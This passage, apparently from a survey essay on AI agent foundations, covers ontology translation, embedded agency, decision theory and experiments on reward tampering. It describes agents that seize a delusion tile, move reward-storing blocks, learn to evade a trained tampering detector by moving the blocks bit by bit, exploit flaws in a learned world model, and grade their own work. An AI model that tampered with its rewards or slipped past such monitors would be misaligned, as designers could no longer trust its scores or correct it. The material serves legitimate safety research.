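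It is less clear how useful these bounds are. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) proposes relaxed conditions but notes that they are still too strict for many natural cases. In a picture of a tree, for example, we would like one variable for the tree's rough shape and others for its branches, but the theory has trouble separating them if the branches are nearly as large as the tree. Each variable in one good model may then correspond to a small group of variables in another, rather than to a single one. This could be enough to carry a goal from one model to the other, but the post also calls for examples less artificial than its own, which uses the sums of biased dice.

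### Choosing the translation that pays

In the paperclip play, the paperclips threw furniture when a new theory lowered their count. An agent that can choose its own translation between the old categories and the new could avoid such a loss by choosing a favourable one. In de Blanc's corridor, it could match all five new cells with the old right-hand cell. Every position would then have a utility of 1, and the agent could stay where it was. This is the original error in another form, since the agent raises its score by changing what counts as success.

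De Blanc's formula excludes the wishful translation because it measures only mismatch, not utility. At the left end of the corridor, the new model assigns probability 1 to the agent seeing the left end, while the wishful translation assigns probability 1 to it seeing the right end, so the mismatch is infinite. A fixed calculation can therefore select the translation by fit alone, just as it selects the model.

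An agent can still choose a map by wishful thinking when several maps fit equally well. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the sealed vault contains glass, and a vault of diamond is worth 1. The correct map gives the vault an expected value of 0.1. A map that swaps diamond and glass fits equally well and gives it 0.9, so an agent that used utility to break ties would choose the swapped map. It could do much the same by repeating a search that has several endpoints and keeping the result with the highest expected utility. Averaging the tied maps would remove this bias, but the vault would then be worth 0.5 whatever was in it, so the agent would no longer care whether it held diamond or glass.

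De Blanc suggests that in practice programmers could write down a family of models in advance and have the utility function translated into all of them before they switch the agent on. The agent then doesn't have to choose a translation. This works only if the family includes the models the agent will need, which is the assumption Soares wants to avoid.

### When the old category was confused

Choosing a translation by its fidelity to the old goal assumes that the old goal was definite. Even the crisp definition of diamond has a flaw. Neopentane is a gas at room temperature, but each of its molecules has one carbon atom bonded to four other carbon atoms, so by the definition a tank of it contains a great deal of diamond. An exact translation into nuclei and electrons preserves this mistake, and an agent that finds neopentane easier to make than gemstones will make neopentane. Correcting the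 mistake requires knowing what the designers meant, which isn't in the old model.

Other categories turn out to cover more than one thing. People used the word "jade" for centuries before chemists found that it referred to two minerals, nephrite and jadeite. Suppose a factory program has the goal of making jade, and 90% of the stones it learned from were nephrite. It can make either 100 kilograms of nephrite or 300 of jadeite.

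| How the old category carries over | Make nephrite | Make jadeite |
|---|---|---|
| Both minerals count in full | 100 | 300 |
| Only the commoner mineral counts | 100 | 0 |
| Each counts according to its share of the old stones | 90 | 30 |

If both minerals behave more like the old model's jade than like anything else in it, de Blanc's method gives the top row. A wishful agent would also choose the top row, because it offers the most utility. Jewellers sell both minerals as jade, so the top row may well be correct. The designers can't tell from the translation alone whether the agent was wishful, so they have to look at how it chose. If they prefer another row, they have to supply that preference themselves.

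*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that researchers have treated a range of problems as one, although the problems differ in difficulty and need different methods. One group concerns granularity and includes the jade case, where the new model divides something the old one treated as a unit.

It is harder to say what staying faithful to the goal requires when the old category referred to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. Suppose an agent's goal is to collect phlogiston, and the agent comes to give modern chemistry a 99% chance of being right and the old theory 1%. If modern chemistry is right, phlogiston doesn't exist and every action scores zero. If the old theory is right, trying to collect phlogiston would bring in 10 units. Trying therefore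 has an expected utility of 0.1, and doing anything else has an expected utility of zero. The agent keeps trying, exactly as it would if it still believed in phlogiston.

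## How the agent represents itself and its own choice

A better model of the world can drop a concept like phlogiston, but it still has to include the agent. If the agent's utility depends on the whole history of the universe, it has to model its own memory, calculations and next action. The paperclip play's author doubted that such a model could fit inside the agent, and asked how the agent could still have a decision to make once the model included its action.

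### Fitting the agent into its own model

The factory program can't hold an exact copy of the world that contains it. Suppose it has N bits of memory, and the rest of the world is a single lamp that is either on or off. The memory has 2^N possible states and the whole world has 2^(N+1), so there are too few memory states for each state of the world to have its own description.

The program could still hold a correct description of its actual world if that description is short. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the starting conditions but lack the computing power to infer their consequences more than very approximately.

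Referring to its own code is easier for the agent. This instruction shows how it can be done: *Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows it prints the whole instruction, including the quoted part. The quoted text doesn't need to contain another copy of itself, because the reader prints it once without quotation marks and once with them. Programmers call this trick quining, and it lets a program obtain its complete source code and reason about it.

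A program that has its own source code can't predict what it will do by running a copy of itself, because the copy would run another copy, and none of them would ever finish. It has to reason about its code in some other way, such as by searching for proofs about it or by learning from its own past behaviour.

A map can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route. No definite route on the map can be correct, however much paper and time the mapmaker has.

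### Actions the agent will not take

The expected-utility rule also needs predictions for the actions the agent will reject. If the agent knows its code well enough to be certain that it will start the machine, it gives every other action a probability of zero. The usual formula for the probability of an outcome B given an action A then fails:

P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A) = 0/0

A little uncertainty makes the formula work but doesn't make its answers sensible. Suppose the program drives a lorry and nearly always takes the left road, which is worth 50 paperclips. The right road is worth 100. The program would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged program would crash. It therefore calculates that going right would yield zero paperclips, and keeps going left. That prediction is accurate because the program would be damaged whenever it went right, but an undamaged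 program would get 100 paperclips by going right.

### The five-and-ten problem

A choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill shows how badly this can go. The agent wants only money, and it knows both its own code and the code of its world. Write A for the agent's output and U for the money it gets. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the world returns 5 if A is 5 and 10 if A is 10. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form

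"If A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y"

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

This looks safe, since the 5 is never the better choice. But if the search is long enough, the agent takes the 5. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. One might expect a sound system of proof to be able to establish, for any sentence, that if the sentence has a proof then it is true. Löb showed that a system can establish this only for sentences it can prove anyway. In symbols, with □P meaning "P has a proof",

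□(□P → P) → □P

The argument also uses the logician's meaning of "if", in which "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. Let P be the statement "If A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent's search will find one.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the 5.
3. The world returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well, because its condition is false.
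5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own proof system can carry out steps 1 to 4, so it can prove this.
6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
7. The agent finds a proof of this kind and takes the 5.

The agent hasn't made a logical mistake or formed a false belief. It can also prove that if it takes the 10 it gets 10, since the world's code guarantees this. Both statements about the 10 are true because the agent never takes the 10. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the proof remains valid.

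Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the 10 the default and the 5 the action that needs a proof. An agent that instead acts on the shortest proof about both bills would take the 10 here, since the direct proof is very short. But if the world's code is rewritten to be harder to follow without changing what it does, the direct proof gets longer while the misleading one hardly changes, so the misleading proof may become the shortest.

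### Forcing the agent to explore

Making the agent unsure of its situation often doesn't remove the problem. If it is 95% certain that it faces the two bills, the same argument can still apply to the cases where it does.

A better repair is to make the agent sometimes take each action, for example by having it switch whenever it becomes too sure what it will do. After enough similar choices, it learns from experience that taking the $10 bill gets it $10. If it takes the $5 bill one time in a hundred, it averages 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = 9.95 dollars, so it loses 5 cents per choice by exploring. Exploring does much more harm if one of the actions would burn down the factory.

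The agent also mustn't be able to predict when it is about to explore, or it might treat what happens then as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. It can also learn the wrong lesson from exploring. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read the applicant's code. A rare, random theft might be profitable, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think it worth punishing. But an applicant who learned from this to steal habitually would not get the job.

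People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who knows they will take the 10 might reason that they would take the 5 only if they were blind. This odd prediction is harmless because it counts against the worse option. A formal agent can be stuck with an equally odd prediction about the better option.

The problem is easy for an outside designer, who can put different agents in the same world and see which gets the most money. But the designer has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and the agent would have to find this division from inside the world.

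### Utility over world programs

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, makes no such division. He asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has its own source code S and an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output Y. The world is a program that takes no input from outside and may contain S, perhaps several times over.

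Since the agent may not know which program is the real world, Dai gives it a list P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Write E for a complete set of histories, one for each program on the list, recording everything that happens when that program runs. The agent then outputs

Y* = argmax_Y Σ_E P_Y(E) · U(E)

where P_Y(E) is the probability of those histories on the supposition that S returns Y when it receives X. Later writers call this updateless decision theory.

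This is a formal answer to the play author's question about the domain of the utility function. The function takes histories of world programs as input, and neither the agent's map nor its camera images have a special place in them. Mennen's utility function also scores programs, but those programs receive the agent's actions as input from outside. LessWrong Wiki's *Updateless decision theory* makes a similar contrast with causal decision theory, which treats the agent's decision as if nothing in the world caused it. In Dai's version, the world program computes the decision as it runs. The agent "chooses" by working out what follows from each result it might return.

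Dai's rule also covers a customer who reads the factory program's code before placing an order, a case that the theorem about realistic agents excludes. The customer is another part of the world program, and the customer's behaviour depends on what S would return.

A later version of the theory has the agent choose all its responses at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a mapping f from inputs to outputs as

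EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

where M(f, E) is the probability of the histories E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best mapping before it looks at its input, and then gives whatever response that mapping assigns to the input.

Suppose the program runs in two factories, numbered 1 and 2, and that they produce 100 paperclips only if one cuts wire while the other bends it. Each copy sees only its own number. If each looks for the best response to that number alone, nothing determines which should cut. If each instead looks for the best mapping from numbers to actions, both choose the same mapping, such as "1 cuts, 2 bends", because they run the same code.

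### Paying for histories that did not happen

Choosing a mapping in advance can mean giving something up later. In a card game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice gets a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob states the probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob understands how Alice thinks, and he is paid in a way that rewards him for stating his true belief.

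| What Alice does | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows low cards | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never shows her card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

If she shows her low cards, Bob knows that any card she hides is high, so she does best to hide every card. But when she is holding a low card, showing it would save her 25 cents. An updateless agent hides it anyway, because hiding it is part of the best mapping from observations to actions.

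Demski and Garrabrant say this game is equivalent to a problem called counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. The predictor asks for a payment if the coin lands tails, and if it lands heads, gives a larger reward to anyone who would have paid after tails. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, an updateless agent pays after tails because its decision affects both outcomes, they have equal weight, and learning which one is real doesn't change the weights.

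This is an odd sort of realism for a paperclip maximiser. With a payment of 10 paperclips on tails and a reward of 100 on heads, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 paperclips on average. After tails, the program gives up 10 real paperclips for the sake of a history that it knows did not happen. It does this because it cares about the whole list of possible worlds, and the actual world is only one of them. Designers who want it to care only about the actual world would have to give up this part of the theory.

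Dai's rule also doesn't specify how to calculate P_Y(E). He leaves this to the agent's "mathematical intuition", which faces the five-and-ten problem again because it has to determine what each world program would do if S returned an output that S won't return. Searching the mappings also takes an enormous amount of computing power. With two actions and 20 bits of input, there are about a million possible inputs and so about 2 to the power of a million mappings. Demski and Garrabrant also observe that choosing in advance makes sense only if the earlier agent could foresee every situation, whereas real agents think of new possibilities as they go along.

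### AIXI inside its world

AIXI avoids these puzzles because it is treated as separate from its environment. Each environment on its list takes the agent's actions as input and returns percepts, without modelling how the actions are produced. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study what happens without this separation. Their "joint AIXI" uses a list of programs that produce the whole history, including the actions. It evaluates an action using these programs' predictions of what will follow.

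The agent's own action then becomes evidence about the world. Suppose there are two equally likely programs. In the first, wire is plentiful, the agent makes paperclips 90% of the time, and making them yields 100. In the second, wire is scarce, the agent makes paperclips 10% of the time, and making them yields 20. Ordinary AIXI doesn't count its action as evidence about the wire, so it expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 from making paperclips. Joint AIXI treats making paperclips as evidence that it is 90% likely to be in the first program, so it expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92.

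Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn one of the simplest possible environments, in which every percept is a copy of the action just taken. If the agent outputs 1 it sees 1, and if it outputs 0 it sees 0. Write ξ for the agent's predictions and a_t for its action at step t. There is an infinite sequence of actions for which

Π_t ξ(percept a_t | history, a_t) → 0

Multiplying the probabilities that the agent gave to each successive copy yields the probability it gave to all the copying so far. For ordinary AIXI, this product can't fall below a fixed multiple of the copying environment's initial weight. If that floor were 1/1,024, AIXI could give the correct percept a probability of one half or less at most ten times, because 0.5^10 is 1/1,024. Joint AIXI has no such floor. For the sequence in the theorem, its confidence in the copy drops below some fixed level less than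 1 infinitely often. If that level were 0.99, the product would be below 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, after 1,000 such drops.

In a second result, Wyeth and Hutter rescale the agent's predictions so that they add up to 1. The original predictions can add up to less because some programs stop early. If joint AIXI gives the copy a probability of 0.6 and the opposite bit 0.01, the rescaled probability of a copy is 0.6/0.61, or about 0.98. They prove that the rescaled agent eventually predicts the next percept correctly in any deterministic environment that a program can compute, whatever actions come before. In the copying world, the original agent's lasting doubt must therefore be mostly about whether the history will break off, since its doubt about which bit comes next shrinks toward zero. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments with an element of chance, though the question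 is open.

The failure is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The troublesome sequence of actions isn't computable, and Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that joint AIXI's policy may never produce it. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments. Wyeth and Hutter think the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to treat the agent and its environment as separate.

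### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

A more thorough repair is to include the agent itself among the possibilities it considers. A prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the actual world a probability above zero, and Bayesian predictions then converge on the truth. Such a prior is hard to construct when the world contains agents that model each other. If we add the first agent's best policy to the second agent's list of possibilities, the second agent's beliefs change, and its best policy may change too. We then have to add that policy to the first agent's list, and so on.

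Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano resolved this circularity in 2015 with reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can query for answers no ordinary program could compute. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle.

Random answers can resolve the paradox that seems to arise when an agent predicts its own choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that asks an oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always says yes, the machine always outputs 0, and if it always says no, the machine always outputs 1, so either answer is wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability exactly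 equals the threshold in the question, here one half. If it says yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly one half and the random answer is allowed.

An AIXI that uses a reflective oracle is in the same computability class as the environments it considers, so those environments can contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent approach to embeddedness, and a known procedure approximates such an oracle ever more closely. They see one serious limitation in the agent's unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to its own thinking.

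Meulemans and colleagues take the approach further. Their agent has beliefs about "universes", each containing both the agent and its surroundings, and it predicts its own actions along with its percepts. Like joint AIXI, it treats its action as evidence. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a similar agent. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will make the same choice as it does, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, so it cooperates. An agent that treated the other's choice as fixed would defect.

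They also prove that another kind of oracle exists, the reflective universal inductor. It answers questions about a predictor that averages over every machine with access to that same oracle. A reflective oracle can distribute the probability that a machine never finishes between the outputs in any way, whereas the new oracle leaves that probability out. But all agents must share the same starting beliefs, and each can ask only a limited number of questions per action, so it can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

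Neither oracle guarantees good predictions about actions the agent never takes. Meulemans and colleagues require the agent's beliefs to give every action some probability, which prevents the 0/0 error. But they show that for any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make each policy look best and that experience never contradicts. An agent that always takes the 5 because it believes the 10 is worthless is like the factory program that never tries its second machine. They conclude that agents need to explore.

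### Learning a model of oneself

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, starts from an agent with limited resources. Such an agent can't decide whether to buy a faster processor by calculating what it would do with one, because it would need the faster processor to do the calculation in time. It can instead learn from its own history. It works out how much utility followed each past action and learns a model that predicts this number. It then picks the action with the highest prediction, without planning any further ahead.

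Suppose the factory program has upgraded its processor three times, and each time its output rose by about 10 paperclips a day. It can predict a similar rise from a fourth upgrade without knowing what its improved self would decide. Hibbard compares this to chess programs, whose playing strength rises with the number of moves they search ahead, regularly enough that people can predict a program's strength before building it. He sees no circularity in the agent's self-model, because an agent with limited history and resources learns only approximate models of itself and of the world.

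Hibbard also lets the agent choose at random, as a defence against rivals who can predict it. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match. A player who would always lose to a better predictor can win half the time by tossing the coin. This requires a private source of randomness. Hibbard dismisses infallible predictors as irrelevant to the real world.

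The method works only for kinds of action that the agent has already tried. Hibbard therefore proposes a training stage in which the designers force upgrades, damage and random choices on the agent. He also proves that an optimal agent won't change its policy, but concedes that the proof doesn't apply to self-modelling agents.

### When the world computes the agent

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, give up the boundary between agent and world altogether. The world computes the agent, as it computes everything else, and may alter or destroy it at any step. Write π_t for the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t, and π_{1:t} for the sequence of these contents so far. Its value is

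V(π_{1:t}) = Σ_{π_{t+1}} ρ(π_{t+1} | π_{1:t}) · [γ_{t+1} · u(π_{1:t+1}) + V(π_{1:t+1})]

Here ρ gives the probability of each thing the world might turn the agent into next, u is the utility function and γ sets the weight of each step. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value among those no longer than the designers are prepared to write.

In their example, the world is a large grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and the agent is a square patch of cells. The utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the patch, its "heart", survives. Moving shapes called gliders can drift in and destroy the heart, so the best starting patch is one that learns to avoid them. The utility function could also count the cells that are on in the whole grid, including those far outside the patch.

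The five-and-ten problem doesn't arise here, because nothing inside the formula has to model the agent acting differently. Orseau and Ring say that only whoever writes the starting program makes a genuine choice. The programmers compare possible programs from outside, and the one they choose needn't contain the utility function in any form. For example, a patch could fill the grid with live cells without representing that goal anywhere. On this view, the designers can refer directly to the world, and the agent only has to behave as they want.

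But the designers then need ρ, a probability for everything the world might do to every program they might write. Hibbard objects that the framework gives no way to calculate ρ, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. The designers are also part of the world, so the framework moves the problem of choice to them without solving it.

Löb's theorem is also a problem for agents of this kind that rewrite themselves. In a working paper released by MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares describe two ways to fail in one model of such agents. Suppose an agent wants to build a successor that takes any action it can prove to be safe. To approve the design, the agent has to show that whatever the successor proves is true, and by Löb's theorem it can't do this in general for a successor with the same proof system. It may therefore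 reject even obviously safe changes. If its designers remove this obstacle carelessly, each version of the agent can trust the next to do an important task, so that the task never gets done.

### Goals about which computations run

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021, utility depends on which computations the world runs and what they return. Roughly, the world runs a computation if its physical state depends on the computation's result. A working calculator that shows 391 for 17 × 23 runs the multiplication, but a stone with "391" scratched into it by chance weathering does not. The theory doesn't need to treat the agent specially, because the agent can locate itself by finding where the world runs the agent's code.

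If the utility function is defined over computations, its domain doesn't depend on any camera or on the agent's position. If the goal is for a certain person's thinking to continue, a film of the person thinking doesn't count. But every goal then has to be about computations, and it isn't obvious which computation runs wherever there is a paperclip.

The theory also restricts which goals are possible. Its test can guarantee that the world runs certain computations, but not that it runs no others. Kosoy therefore requires utility never to fall when the world runs an additional computation. This requirement, called the monotonicity principle, conflicts with common moral views. Suppose the designers want to give a happy simulated mind a value of 5, no mind a value of 0, and a suffering mind a value of −5. The principle requires the suffering mind's value to be at least 0. An agent with one processor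 would still run the happy mind, but if it had a spare processor, it would have no reason to avoid running the suffering mind too. Adding a constant to all three values doesn't help, because the suffering mind must still score at least as high as no mind.

### Self-reference or the wrong score

We can test whether a fault comes from self-reference by moving the agent outside its world and seeing whether the fault remains. Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser uses the delusion box even when its code and memory are outside, so its fault lies in what it scores. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues also maximise a reward that arrives with their percepts, so they could predict themselves and each other perfectly and still tamper with those percepts.

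The agent that takes the 5 has the opposite problem. It scores the actual money, and it would take the 10 if someone outside worked out the result of each action for it. Many other failures need both conditions. For example, the factory program can delete the jams from its record only because the record is part of the world, and it has a reason to do so only if its score depends on its later beliefs.

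Self-reference can also produce behaviour that looks like wireheading. Suppose the factory program scores real paperclips and chooses by searching for proofs, as the agent with the two bills does. It can make 10 paperclips, or it can falsify its map and have time to make only 5. If making 10 is its default, the same seven steps lead it to a proof that leaving the map alone would produce no paperclips, so it falsifies the map. Its designers might conclude that the utility function was scoring the map, but correcting the function would not change the behaviour, because it already scores the real paperclips in the warehouse.

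## What experiments show

The paperclip play's author wanted a toy program for testing intuitions about self-deception. One such program would hold a complete description of a small simulated world, including itself. It would search for an output that provably leads to many paperclips, give that output once and stop. An output that only altered the program's copy of its goal would not meet the condition the program started with, so the search would reject it. But this program never observes anything or revises its model, and most of the problems arise in agents that do both.

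Researchers have since built agents that learn from observation and can interfere with their own sensors or rewards. The earliest is a small version of the ideal maximiser in the theorems. The later ones are neural networks, and nobody knows whether they maximise expected utility. The networks' behaviour shows what a training signal produces, but it can't confirm or refute a theorem about ideal agents.

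### A tile that rewrites the reward

According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), researchers had proved many results about AIXI and related agents, but nobody had studied how these agents behave in practice. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis by John Aslanides, presents software that runs simplified versions of these agents in a web browser. The main agent searches a grid maze for a tile that dispenses large rewards. It assigns a probability to each maze on a finite list, updates these as it moves, and plans six steps ahead by sampling possible futures.

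In one demonstration, another tile changes the agent's sensors so that they register every later reward as about 10^16. The agent at first searches for the dispenser. Once the tile is within six steps, the agent abandons the search and goes straight to it. After that, every action earns the maximum reward, and the agent does nothing useful.

A reward maximiser should behave this way once it is sure it has a delusion box. The demonstration doesn't show how an agent would become sure, because this agent's model must already predict what the tile does: the agent heads for the tile before ever stepping on it. The reward is also so large that there was little doubt about the outcome. Even if the agent had given the tile only a one in a billion chance of working, the expected reward would still have been ten million points a step.

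Experiments with the same software show that a knowledge-seeking agent, the exception in Ring and Orseau's argument, may have no use for a delusion box and still spend its time watching random noise. Aslanides put a source of noise beside the starting point. Two agents that seek improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the noise. A third, which values an observation only for how much it changes the agent's beliefs, explored normally. In an ordinary maze, over 50 runs of 200 steps, the third agent explored an average of 98.8% of the maze, against 86.9% and 72.7% for the others.

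Another agent began with a strong belief that the squares around it were traps. It lost 1 point a step by standing still but would have lost 5 points a step forever in a trap, so it never moved and never discovered that there were no traps. This is the same mistake that the factory program makes when it never tries its second machine.

### Rewards made of movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world, built at DeepMind, with no separate channel for rewards. The distance between two blocks stores the reward, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies every reading after that. The agent's task is to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10.

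Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained several neural networks on this task in a companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). They counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from rewards read off the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
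| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Learns from ratings of the actions it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Learns from ratings of other actions | 6% | 13.7 |
| Receives the true rewards directly | 6% | 14.8 |

These figures are averages over two training runs, with 5,000 test episodes. Results varied little between runs, except that the standard agent's tampering rate (top row) varied by 20% across three runs. The agent in the bottom row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% measures how often an agent knocks into them by accident. A baseline like this is necessary because Kumar and colleagues, as they admit, have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks in working order.

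The standard agent typically went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. It had learned by trial and error that moving the blocks raised its reward, whereas Aslanides's agent had been given a model of what its tile would do.

The penalty in the second row came from another neural network, which Uesato and colleagues had trained on labelled examples to recognise tampering. This detector caught every episode of tampering by a separate standard agent. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes. The agent exploited the detector's flaws, as Mennen had expected would happen with any list of forbidden actions. When the agent couldn't falsify its rewards, the penalty reduced accidental tampering from 6% to 2%, so the detector was useful only when the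 agent had nothing to gain by evading it.

### Ratings for actions not taken

The agents in the third and fourth rows learn from a simulated supervisor, who rates each action by its long-term consequences. They favour the action with the highest rating now, without planning ahead. This removes most of the tampering, because the agents have no reason to walk over to the blocks. They still interfere with the blocks when they come close enough while collecting apples.

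Uesato and colleagues reduce this further with a method they call decoupled approval. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It performs one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and training updates the policy using only that rating.

Suppose the supervisor rates working at 1 and moving the blocks at 0, but moving the blocks adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. The agent chooses each action half the time.

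| Which action the rating is about | Average rating for working | Average rating for moving the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The action the agent performs | 1 | 10 |
| An action drawn independently | 6 | 5 |

In the lower row, the agent moves the blocks half the time whichever action it evaluates, so both ratings rise by an average of 5 and working still has the higher rating.

To state this generally, let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(k) its honest rating, and c the amount that interference adds. Let g(k) be the change that training makes to the policy for each point of rating. The average change is then

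E[(δ(k) + c) · g(k)] = E[δ(k) · g(k)] + E[c] · E[g(k)] = E[δ(k) · g(k)]

The first step works because c depends on the action performed, which the agent draws independently of k. The second step works because g(k) averages to zero, since making some actions more likely makes others less likely. So, on average, training changes the policy exactly as it would with honest ratings.

The proof assumes that interference adds the same amount to every rating. Suppose instead that moving the blocks added 10 only to the rating for moving the blocks, as might happen if the agent persuaded its supervisor that tampering was a good idea. The average rating would then be 5 for moving the blocks and still 1 for working, so the agent would learn to tamper.

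The method also needs a supervisor who can already judge actions well. Uesato and colleagues derived theirs from the agent trained on the true rewards, but a designer outside a simulation would not have those rewards. The resulting agent still learns to do whatever earns high ratings, so it is not a realist in any strong sense. However, its own interference with the ratings no longer favours one action over another.

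### Searching for the model's mistakes

An agent that scores possible futures with its present model has no reason to corrupt that model. This doesn't help if the model is already wrong, and a planner that searches the model thoroughly is likely to find its errors.

In the classic example, *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a version of Doom where monsters shoot fireballs and the score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100. One neural network learned to compress the images, and another learned to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned model and tested it in the real game.

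The controller's goal was to survive, and it could not retrain the model. In early experiments, it still found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting at all in some episodes. It could also move in a way that extinguished fireballs as they started to form, but neither trick worked in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to raise a setting called the temperature, which makes the model's predictions more random. A trick that depends on one precise prediction then becomes less reliable.

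| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did no better than chance in the real game, where random play averages 210. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so almost any behaviour earned a perfect score, with little need for clever searching. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller did better there than in training. Individual scores varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 556 around the best average.

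The designers also couldn't have found the best temperature from the model alone, because scores in the model are highest at 0.10, which gives the worst result in the real game.

More searching can make this problem worse. Suppose the factory program compares familiar plans, which each really make 50 paperclips, with unfamiliar ones, which each really make 20. Its predictions are right on average, but their random errors have a standard deviation of 2 for familiar plans and 20 for unfamiliar ones. If it compares ten plans of each type, the highest prediction will average about 53 for familiar plans and 51 for unfamiliar ones. With a thousand of each, the averages are about 56 and 85, so the program will usually pick an unfamiliar plan that it predicts will make about 85 paperclips but that really makes 20.

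An ideal Bayesian agent with accurate starting beliefs would avoid this problem because it would know that a very high prediction for an unfamiliar plan is probably an error, and would lower the prediction before comparing the plan with others. The theorems about realistic agents therefore still hold, but a real agent gets this protection only if its model can estimate where its predictions are unreliable. Ha and Schmidhuber say that models which estimate their own uncertainty help but don't fully solve the problem.

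For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber suggest alternating between the model and the world. The controller plays the real game, the model learns from the new recordings, and the controller trains again in the improved model. If the controller tries to extinguish a real fireball and dies, the next model can learn from that failure. One round was enough for Doom, so their experiment doesn't show how well the cycle would work on a harder task. The cycle also depends on the agent being able to make mistakes in the real world without doing serious harm.

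The case is still a standard warning. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells it and concludes that an agent whose environment is a world model "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network". A different utility function would not have helped, because survival was the right goal.

### Language models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly have language models judge the models' own answers during training, which may let a model influence its reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when a model's grade for its own work becomes its reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, deciding whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each task had 100 examples, which they reused during training.

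In the control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself between 0 and 1, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "self-grade" condition, the grade was the reward.

The theoretical argument is a simpler version of the delusion box argument, because here the model can always give itself a reward of 1. If honest work earns at most r per step, where r is below 1, the model gains at least 1 − r by giving itself 1 now instead, whatever happens later.

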